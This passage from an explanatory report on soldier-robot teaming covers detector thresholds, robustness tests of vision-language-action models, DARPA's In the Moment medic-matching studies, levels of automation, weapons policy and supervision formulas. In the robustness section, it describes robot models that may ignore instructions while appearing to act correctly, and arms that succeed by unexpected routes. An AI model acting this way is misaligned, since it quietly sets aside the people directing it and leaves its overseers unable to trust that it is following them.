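A hand-written rule always produces the same action from the same score, and anyone who can read the pseudocode knows what the robot will do at a score of 0.7. Any errors in the rule come from the people who wrote it. The rule is fixed only until someone changes the file. According to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), an operator can give Nav2 a different behaviour tree for each run, so the same vehicle may behave differently from one run to the next.

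The detector is fixed in a different way. Engineers usually freeze its weights after training, so it learns nothing in the field. If the lead robot loses a wheel to the mine under the leaves, the robot behind it still scores a similar patch at 0.4, whereas a scout who saw the explosion would be more careful around wet leaves. Although the weights don't change, nobody can read a million of them and list what the model will do. People can only test it, and a test covers only the pictures in it. This makes it hard to predict when the robot will stop, even with a simple rule like "stop at 0.7", because the rule depends on the detector's score.

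Weights that are frozen during a mission can still be updated between missions. Brandon Perelman, who manages another Army Research Laboratory programme, told Mobility Engineering Technology that soldiers will get tools to correct a robot's behaviour with human-guided machine learning, and that the aim is to keep refining the software as adversaries adapt. An update may fix the problem with leaves but make another error more common. What a squad learned about its robot last month may no longer hold, so the unit needs to record which version it is using and repeat at least a short test after each change.

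Newer robots take goals in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single trained model that turns camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" directly into the robot's movements. No one has written a rule for that box or shelf. The model's weights are still fixed, but the possible instructions are unlimited, so testers can cover only a tiny part of them.

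Most published tests of these models use robot arms at a table, often in simulation, where researchers can change one thing at a time. The results suggest that changed conditions can sharply reduce performance, but they don't give a failure rate for a vehicle outdoors. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven models completed 79 to 97 per cent of their tasks under normal conditions, but only about 40 to 63 per cent when the researchers disturbed the inputs, the movements or the objects. Hiding part of the scene did the most damage, cutting the average success rate to about a third of normal. A delay between command and movement cut it to about half of normal, and adding distracting objects cut it to 78 per cent of normal. A robot on a jammed radio link routinely faces partly hidden objects and delayed commands.

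Scores under normal conditions were a poor guide to which model would do better under disturbance. AVA-VLA scored 95 per cent in normal conditions and CogACT 94, but under disturbance AVA-VLA scored 50 per cent and CogACT 58.

*Colosseum V2* (2026) tested robot models with instructions that had been reworded without changing their meaning. A model called π0.5, working with two arms, lost 64 per cent of its normal success rate, and 91 per cent when the instruction consisted of random English words. Another model, ACT, lost almost nothing under any change of wording, and the researchers suspect that it ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changed wording affected the models it tested less than most other changes did, and attributes this partly to models inferring the task from the picture. Their performance fell most when the camera angle or the robot's starting position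 changed. If a robot acts correctly however a soldier words his instruction, it may therefore be ignoring his words, and he would find out only when he wanted something the scene didn't suggest.

A robot's behaviour can also change without affecting whether it completes its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared the movements of robot arms as well as their results, and found that under disturbed inputs an arm could still succeed while moving quite differently. This hardly matters for an arm over a table, but a supply robot that reached its platoon by detouring through a field would also count as successful, even if the field hadn't been cleared of mines.

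### Can a machine have judgement?

Some philosophers and soldiers hold that judgement belongs to someone who can be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did, and that a just war requires someone who can be. A related argument is that a soldier knows from experience what a wound or a death means, and that this knowledge shapes how he weighs a risk. Peter Layton makes a version of this argument in *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that AI is "not passionate, creative or politically minded", and that it optimises a task without concern for what the task is.

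Layton is writing about software that advises commanders, but his expectation that machines will favour whatever people can count also applies to the track. A cost map is an extreme case, because it leaves out the platoon's need for ammunition before dark unless someone turns that need into a number. The scout proposed the lane behind the houses because, given the commander's intent, three hours was too long to wait. The robot would wait however long it took, whatever the platoon needed. Layton also suggests that decision software may have pushed Ukraine towards static, attritional fighting in 2023, though he calls this "conceivable, but unprovable".

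The argument from responsibility is weaker for a supply robot than for a weapon. An investigation can find who chose 0.7, who accepted the test results and who sent the robots out without a scout. Finding who is responsible is much harder when an armed machine acts with no one in contact. The research review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* describes the most acute case in any field as the question of whether weapons may act alone once communications fail, and says that current doctrine does not settle who is accountable.

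Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, takes the opposite view and has argued since the late 2000s that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a threat is uncertain, and it doesn't act from fear, anger or revenge. Arkin also pointed out that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, as the fire commander did when he was sure he was going to a trash fire. He presented better compliance with the laws of war as a goal for research on narrow missions and did not claim that robots had reached it.

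Simple formulas beat professionals in the review Kahneman and Klein cite, which gives some general support for the value of consistency. A detector also doesn't lose concentration on the third night without sleep, although mud on its lens can have a similar effect. But consistency helps only when the answer is right. Ten tired scouts would make different mistakes, and one might well stop at the leaves, whereas ten robots with the same weights and the same view would all drive on. An enemy can also exploit this consistency. Once he has seen a tin stop the convoy, he can lay twenty of them and send drones after the halted vehicles.

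Others think trained systems have already weakened the contrast. The fire officers in Klein's interviews learned from many examples and often couldn't explain what they had noticed, and a trained detector is similar in both respects. Robots also have a counterpart to the mental simulation in a recognition-primed decision. The controller on the *TravSUITE* vehicle uses a model of how the vehicle moves to predict where different steering and throttle inputs would take it, and favours the inputs with the best predicted scores.

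This comparison seems right about recognition but much less convincing about surprise. The officer in the burning house ordered his crew out before he knew what was wrong, because the heat and the quiet didn't fit together. A robot can respond to a mismatch only if a designer has foreseen that kind of mismatch or trained the robot to measure it. The controller's simulation also covers only the penalties in its map, so it may predict the wheel's path over the leaves perfectly but include nothing about why the village is empty.

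### In the Moment

The clearest attempt to build a particular person's judgement into software is In the Moment, a programme launched by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency (DARPA, 2022). It covers decisions with no agreed right answer, beginning with battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties when there aren't enough medics for everyone. Accuracy is hard to define in such cases, so the programme tests whether medics will hand decisions to software that decides the way they would. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate. DARPA chose separate teams of companies to measure medics, build the software and run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

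The software starts with a profile of the medic's attributes, such as how strongly he favours casualties from his own unit. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) gives each attribute a value between 0 and 1. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the companies that build the software, a language model rates each possible action on those attributes, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the action whose ratings are closest to the medic's profile. Suppose a medic's value for favouring his own unit is 0.2. If the language model rates "treat our soldier first" at 0.9 and "treat the stranger first" at 0.1, the distances from the medic's value are 0.7 and 0.1, so the software treats the stranger first. This design counts the action closest to the medic's profile as correct, although it may be medically wrong.

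A prompt can set even a language model's willingness to break a rule. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) includes a prompt for "low protocol focus", which allows the model to make exceptions when it believes a rule was not meant for the situation. That is close to this report's description of professional judgement, but the prompt only gives permission. It doesn't show whether the model can recognise such a situation.

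The early results were weak. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies from one of the teams that measure medics. The first, with ten people, showed that participants' choices fell into distinguishable styles. The second, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, found no significant link between how closely the software matched participants and how much they trusted it. The researchers had about 12 questions per attribute, although their preliminary analysis had suggested 30 to 50.

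For the third study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each injury. A closer match now predicted trust and delegation for one attribute, the wish to save as many lives as possible. For the other, concern for survivors' quality of life, it did so only after the researchers rescored the same answers with a new method, so that result needs another study before it counts as a finding.

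*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a later, larger study of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each saw decisions by software matched to them and by unmatched baseline software, and had to choose which should take over. They chose the matched software 85 per cent of the time. The link between match and trust was statistically significant but small, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

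The 85 per cent in the slides measures preference for matched software over baseline software. Medics who had to pick one of two programs picked the one more like themselves. The figure equals the programme's target for its second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's earlier account also describes the target as a measure of preference, but its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, up from 60 per cent. Nobody has shown that medics would delegate 85 per cent of their decisions, or that more patients would live if they did.

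British researchers have repeated the method. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, describes trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants answered desktop scenarios, then worked through mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had been judging was software. The account gives no results.

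Software matched to a person also copies that person's faults. One attribute in both countries' trials is a tendency to favour casualties with whom the medic has a connection. Dstl tests this with patients whose injuries are comparable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. If a medic put his own side first, software that copied him would match him better than software that followed the law, and by the programme's own measure he might trust the copy more.

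## Dividing tasks between soldier and robot

Autonomy allocation means deciding which tasks a robot does alone, which the soldier does, and which they share. Engineers and psychologists have proposed methods for this since 1951, and designers still use most of them, often in combination.

### Comparing people and machines

The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the first well-known method for dividing tasks between people and machines in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). They listed what each did better. People were better than the machines of the time at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, drawing general conclusions from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repeating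 routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

A designer who uses the list gives each task to the soldier or the robot, whichever does it better. On the resupply run, the robots would drive and the soldier would judge the objects they stop for.

The entries on the list go out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember. A bigger problem, which Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, is that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and these may not add up to a sensible job. Automation also creates new work. When the robot drives, someone has to watch it drive, and people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better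 at", Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

Writers on military robots still compare the strengths of people and machines. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) writes that machines are better at handling large amounts of data, repeating precise tasks and reacting quickly, while people are better at understanding context and using knowledge that nobody has written down. A program may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in a picture, he writes, but it won't understand why their commander put them there.

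Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that engineers should train a detector to find what people miss, even if it finds fewer objects overall, a point that Fitts's list lacks. In an invented example, a track hides 20 mines and a soldier watching the drone's video would spot 12 of them. One detector finds those 12 and two more, so together they find 14. Another finds only six, but all six are among the eight that the soldier misses, so together they find 18, even though the first detector looks more than twice as good when tested alone. This calculation assumes that the soldier keeps looking as carefully when he has a detector, which he may not.

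### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the division of tasks between human and machine as a matter of degree in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels of automation, given here in the simplified form that most later writers use.

| Level | What the machine does |
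|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
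| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to a busy soldier. Suppose the lead robot finds the track blocked and its planner suggests the lane behind the houses. At level 5 the robot waits for the soldier to approve the lane. At level 6 it might give him 30 seconds to object before driving in. If he spends that time freeing the other robot from a ditch, his silence counts as consent.

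*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows each stage a different level of automation. Separate levels are needed to describe a robot that drives by itself but asks about every suspected mine. The resupply robots gather and analyse pictures at a high level of automation, leave the decision about a flagged object to the soldier, and then carry out his choice by themselves.

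To set the levels of automation, the designer first considers how each would affect the person's workload, situational awareness, vigilance and skills, then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information where it is reliable, but advised more caution in automating high-stakes decisions.

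Later experiments largely support that advice. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, and this harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. Most of this research took place in simulators, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in the field.

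The stages are harder to separate in a real robot than in theory. The robot stops only when the mine detector's score reaches 0.7, so it did not stop for the mine under wet leaves, which scored 0.4, and the soldier never saw a picture. Whoever set that threshold made part of the soldier's decision. An assessor should therefore count setting it as a decision, even though a designer would normally class the detector as analysis and say that the soldier decides.

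### Calling a play

A level of automation set at the factory suits only some moments of a mission. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed letting the person choose the level during the mission, as a coach calls plays during a game.

A play is a named template for a task, divided into subtasks that have the same names for the soldier and in the software. The soldier can call the play and leave the details to the software, or set as many of them as he likes. For the resupply run, the play "deliver" might include the route, the distance between robots, the stop threshold and what to do if the radio link fails. On a quiet day the soldier calls "deliver" and accepts the standard settings. After the scout's report from the village, he calls it with the lane as the route, the drone 500 m ahead, the second robot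 well behind, and a stop threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.7 between the houses.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2005). Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, steering the robots by hand, or both. People who could use both generally won more often and finished sooner. This is encouraging for the interface, but a game has clear rules and a clear result, so the study is weak evidence of how the interface would perform in a platoon.

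Miller and Parasuraman acknowledge that delegating more to a machine leaves a person with less to do but makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict, while keeping more control takes more attention. Somebody also has to write the plays (the routines a soldier can call on) before the mission, and if no play fits the situation, the squad has to steer the robot by hand. A play can also mislead if the soldier and the programmer understand it differently. "Hold" might mean stopping where the robot is or driving to the nearest cover, and the unit should find out which in training.

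A play also does not include the commander's intent, so if the platoon moves back, the robot will keep delivering to an empty position until someone calls a different play.

### Fixed or changing allocation

Most units begin with a fixed allocation, in which the soldier and the robot each keep the same tasks throughout the mission. This is easy to teach, and everyone knows who is watching for what. It is also easier to test because there is only one arrangement to try. The disadvantage is that work arrives unevenly. The soldier may have nothing to do for 40 minutes, and then one robot flags an object while another loses traction and the platoon leader calls on the radio.

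The division of tasks can change with the workload. Researchers call it adaptable when the person changes it and adaptive when the machine does.

The best evidence for adaptive allocation in this setting comes from a simulated reconnaissance mission. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had participants identify targets from an uncrewed aircraft, plan a ground robot's route, answer radio messages and notice changes on a map. One group did everything by hand, another always had software that recognised targets, and a third had the software only once they began to miss changes on the map. Both groups with software noticed more changes and reported less workload than the group without, and the adaptive group did best on both measures.

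Temporarily giving a task back to people can also help them monitor automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants watch an automated system for faults during a simulated flight. Those who did the task by hand for a while were better at spotting failures after the automation resumed. A soldier who drives each robot by hand for a few minutes on a safe stretch may benefit in the same way, and the practice also slows the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

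With adaptive allocation, the soldier may not notice when a task switches between him and the robot. Autopilots that changed mode by themselves have sometimes surprised airline pilots, and a soldier under fire has even less attention to spare for a small symbol on a screen. He may also lose control when he most wants it. If he makes every switch himself, he always knows which tasks are his, but he has to remember to delegate when he is already overloaded.

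In a small unit, the soldier supervising the robots should normally decide when control passes between soldier and robot, within limits that the platoon leader sets before the mission. The robot should make that decision in two cases. The first is when a person could not react in time, as when someone steps in front of a moving robot. The US Air Force accepts the same principle in its F-16 fighters, where a system called Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the aircraft is climbing. The second case is when the soldier cannot act because the link is down.

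Any automatic change made to relieve a busy soldier should make the robot wait rather than take more risks. Raising the stop threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 whenever the soldier has three unanswered alerts would reduce his work, but it would make the robots more likely to drive over a mine when nobody is checking. It is usually better to halt the second robot under trees until he is free. A robot halted in the open is a target, so the unit has to choose the waiting places beforehand.

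### Why levels can mislead designers

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson sharply criticise levels of autonomy. They point out that "autonomy" covers at least two properties, which a single number on a scale doesn't distinguish: a machine may be able to do something without help, or it may be free to do it without asking permission. The resupply robots are able to take the lane behind the houses but aren't permitted to, while a robot permitted to drive through tall grass may get stuck in it.

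They also object to levels as a road map for development, because numbered levels imply that level 7 is an improvement on level 5 and that a machine at the top needs no people. In their view, a more capable machine usually takes on harder work, which needs more coordination with people. The Ukrainian Khartiia soldiers' self-driving mission fits this view, since it began with people scanning the route and ended with people supervising the mission. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when it recommended that the department stop organising its work around levels of autonomy.

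Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels of automation in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Designers have to decide how much control the person keeps, and experiments show that the choice affects performance. She and the critics of levels can both be right if designers use levels to describe one task under stated conditions. In a contract, "a level 7 robot" is meaningless, but a unit can test the requirement that "the robot reroutes around obstacles of up to 20 m and then informs the operator."

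### Starting from the kind of task

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, used Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skill, rule and knowledge to decide which tasks to automate. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates, as long as the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are complete and someone can reliably tell which one applies. For knowledge-based tasks, the machine should help by organising information, and the person should decide. Cummings added a fourth, higher level, expertise, for the judgement that experienced people use when uncertainty is greatest, and left those tasks to people.

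This gives designers a reason to leave the scout's decision about the village to a person. It also explains why autopilots came long before self-driving trucks, since a cruising aircraft meets little that its sensors can't handle.

The weakness of allocating tasks by category is that a task can change category within a few metres. Driving on a dry track is skill-based, but driving up to a flooded crossing is knowledge-based, because the robot or the soldier has to work out how deep the water is. A designer who simply assigns driving to the robot has not allocated the task at the crossing. Trained models also blur the categories, since a detector recognises patterns that nobody has written down as rules.

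### How the parties depend on each other

All these methods are used to decide who should do a task. *Coactive Design* (2014), by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, instead examines how the soldier and the robot could help each other do it. Its method, interdependence analysis, is the most useful for a small unit.

The analyst lists the tasks and breaks them into steps. For each step, the analyst assesses whether each party could do all of it reliably, do all of it but not reliably, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. The analyst then considers whether help from the others would be essential, would make the step more reliable or more efficient, or would be impossible. Wherever help is possible, the designer has to decide whether to support it. Supporting it means ensuring that each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next,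 and direct or influence it.

The robot can detect mines on the track, for example, but not reliably. The soldier can't do it alone because he is kilometres away, but he could make detection more reliable if he saw the doubtful pictures. The robot therefore has to send him every picture that scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so that he can see where its detection is uncertain. He has to know that the robot slows down at these places, or he may take the slowing for a fault. He also has to be able to mark a patch as forbidden, and the robot has to keep that mark when it clears its map. A plan that said only "mine detection: robot" would leave out all these requirements.

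Soldiers in good squads can tell a lot about each other without equipment. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, notes that members of the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait. It describes such units as hard to build even when all the members are people, and expects that the Army will have to adapt civilian experience considerably before using it. A soldier who knows how a comrade moves can often tell that something is wrong before anyone speaks. With a robot, designers have to build that signal, and the soldier has to learn it.

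Johnson's group, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used the method to prepare for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which people remotely directed robots through disaster tasks. Its team won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the final in 2015. The results show that the method works when skilled engineers use it, but not how much of the success was due to the method rather than their skill. The analysis is also slow, and a unit has to review the table after each new sensor or software update because any of these can change an entry.

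### The resupply run, task by task

The table divides the tasks of the run among the soldier at the near end of the track, the two robots and the people who can help. It assumes one soldier, two robots and a drone. More robots per soldier (a higher fan-out) would change several entries.

| Task | Who acts | Who can help | If that party fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | Soldier, choosing from the planner's routes | The planner measures distance and slope; the platoon knows the ground | The robots start on a bad route, and the drone may reveal it only after they have left |
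| Drive | Robots | Soldier, by remote control | A robot gets stuck and blocks the track; the soldier drives it out or sends the other around it |
| Detect mines | Detectors on the robots and drone | Soldier, who looks at doubtful pictures; a scout on foot | A robot drives over the mine, and no later step catches the error |
| Judge a flagged object | Soldier | The drone, with a view from another angle; engineers by radio | He loses time over a tin or a robot to a mine |
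| Leave the route | Soldier, within limits set by the platoon leader | The planner finds a way; the drone searches it first | The robots enter unsearched ground, or the ammunition arrives after dark |
| React to civilians | Robots stop for anyone close; soldier decides what to do next | The platoon, or a scout who can speak to them | A robot may hit someone, or a crowd may gather around a halted one |
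| React to a lost link | Robots, by a rule the soldier chose before the run | The drone, by relaying the radio signal | A robot waits in the open or drives on with nobody watching |

Mine detection is the weakest row in the table because no later check would catch a missed mine, whereas mistakes in most other tasks leave someone time to correct them. The platoon should therefore put its limited scouting effort into mine detection. The detection threshold should be set by the platoon leader, who answers for any loss, rather than by an engineer who won't be there.

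The robot and the soldier each handle part of the reaction to civilians. The robot stops when a person is within 10 m, because stopping has to happen at once and a rule does this well. The soldier judges what the people are doing, which takes knowledge of the village. A family pushing a cart may need only a minute to pass, while a man who walks up to the robot with a phone in his hand may be curious or may be reporting its position. A robot that drove around people by itself might also leave the searched part of the track.

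The soldier decides in advance what the robot does if the link is lost, although this entry looks like the most autonomous one. He has to choose between stopping at once, returning to the last place with a signal and continuing to the platoon. If the commander's intent is to get the ammunition there before dark and the drone has just searched the last kilometre, continuing may be best. If there are people on the track, continuing is the worst choice, because nobody could stop the robot if its detector missed a child. The soldier could set different rules for different stretches, such as "continue" on the empty final kilometre and "stop" near the village.

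### Decisions about force

The methods above aren't enough to allocate tasks that involve a weapon, and the table includes none. A wrong decision to fire may kill a civilian, whereas a wrong decision about a tin delays the platoon by a few minutes. The law of war also places duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack. Better performance at a task is therefore not a sufficient reason to let a machine decide to fire.

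The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that judgement need not mean manual control of the weapon.

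US policy does not require a "human in the loop", though this is a common misconception. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the policy in force before 2023 neither used the phrase nor banned autonomous weapons. The same is true of the 2023 version.

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon that an operator can step in and stop is called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks is a specific group, but an operator who approves a class in advance, such as any tank of a given model, has not selected a target.

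Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions depend on the intended use, and one covers operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, such as the robots on the track. If the platoon added an escort vehicle with a gun that shoots down attacking drones by itself while the soldier can stop it, the gun would need testing and a legal review but no senior review. If the unit wanted the same gun to fire at people by itself, the gun would need the senior approvals. The directive doesn't cover the resupply robots, which carry no weapon, and it gives the platoon no guidance on where to set the mine threshold.

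The directive's 2023 wording may not last. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so a unit should check before relying on the 2023 text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgement.

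According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The unpublished text describes current practice as a person initiating actions, and a future in which AI does so "with human monitoring". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that would be a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing only current practice.

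### The Fort Knox trial

A trial in October 2026 shows how tasks are currently divided between operators and armed robots. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, drawing on a DARPA blog post, describes four ground vehicles working together at Fort Knox in Kentucky. An operator received a tip and satellite pictures about a simulated threat, then sent the vehicles to search the area. One scouted ahead, and the others followed to cover it. The team fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to assess the result.

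Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all movement and detection was autonomous, but that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". In the four-stage model, the robots gathered and analysed information and moved by themselves, and a person decided whether to fire. If the operator chose each target, the vehicles were semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, which allows software in semi-autonomous systems to detect and point out targets as long as an operator selects them.

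As with the mine detector, the machine makes a hidden decision about what the operator sees, but here the stakes are higher. The operator approves or refuses what the robots show him, and he never sees what they fail to detect, whether it is a second enemy vehicle or a family sheltering behind the first. His judgement about whether to fire therefore depends on how much of the area he can see and how long he has to look. An operator who could send the drone back for another look could exercise much more judgement than one who has only a box on a screen and a button.

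The account doesn't include the number of false detections, the number of times the operator refused approval, or the time between detection and approval. DARPA says the vehicles are ready for other missions, including carrying supplies, but a demonstration on a training range can't establish that. Another test, with serving soldiers, was due in December, and its results should include those three figures.

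### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and protocols restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report set out elements that a future agreement could contain but left the agreement's legal form open.

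The member states met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) explains that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026 and that campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate.

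The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold back the rest. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states behind an October UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument. That wording leaves open whether the instrument should be binding, which may explain the higher number.

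The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Under such rules, an escort gun that fires only at drones could remain lawful, but one that selected human targets by itself could not. Existing law already applies to both. States and the people who decide to use such weapons remain responsible for them, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, according to the UN's position as reported by Prompt Media.

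## How many robots one soldier can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots one person can supervise the fan-out. The fan-out depends on how long each robot can work unattended and how much of the soldier's time each robot takes when it needs him. The soldier at the near end of the track supervises two ground robots and a drone, and the platoon leader wants to know whether he could manage more. A simple formula gives a first estimate, which is usually too high. All the platoon's figures in this section are illustrative.

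### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe what happens when a person stops attending to a robot. The robot works well for a while, and then its performance drops because it meets an obstacle, drifts off course or finishes its instructions. Neglect time is how long the robot's performance stays above the lowest level its user will accept. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

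Suppose a resupply robot drives for 8 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes. It uses 2 minutes in every 10, or a fifth of the soldier's time. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can drive alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a soldier's attention, one soldier can supervise 8/2 + 1 = 5 robots. While the first drives alone, he attends to the other four in turn, and he returns to the first just as its 8 minutes end.

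A remotely driven vehicle has a neglect time close to zero, because a driver who looks away for a few seconds may steer it into a ditch. Its fan-out is therefore 1, as it is for most Ukrainian ground robots today.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. If the platoon halved the robots' speed, the robots would take twice as long to reach each obstacle. Neglect time would rise to 16 minutes and fan-out to 9, but the ammunition would arrive an hour later. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that accepts only precise logical statements about its surroundings. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the statements could take so much effort that the robot would need more attention than a simpler one.

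Neglect time also depends on the ground, because a robot meets more obstacles in dense woodland than on a dry track. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring it by giving the robot random starting points and goals and timing how long it keeps making progress. A unit can do this with a stopwatch on ground similar to what it will cross. It should record the spread as well as the average. A robot that needs help after 15 minutes half the time and after 1 minute the other half has an average neglect time of 8 minutes, but it would occupy the soldier almost continuously when several 1-minute intervals came in a row.

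Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood infer it from the number of robots a person actually keeps running. If a soldier keeps three robots going and each runs alone for 8 minutes, each interaction must take 8/(3 − 1) = 4 minutes, even if he touches the controls for only one of those minutes.

### Waiting time

Five robots would keep the soldier busy every minute, and the arrangement would work only if each robot needed help at the moment he finished with the last one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, during which a robot needs help and nobody is giving it any. A robot may wait because the soldier is busy with another one, or because he hasn't noticed that it has a problem. Their formula is:

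fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry track, help always immediate | 8 min | 2 min | 0 | 5 |
| Dry track, robots wait for help | 8 min | 2 min | 2 min | 3 |
| Jamming | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min | 1.5 |

Under jamming, the soldier can supervise one robot, rounding down to a whole number. That robot would drive itself for only 2 minutes in every 6, and the soldier might do better to drive it himself if the jamming left him a usable link.

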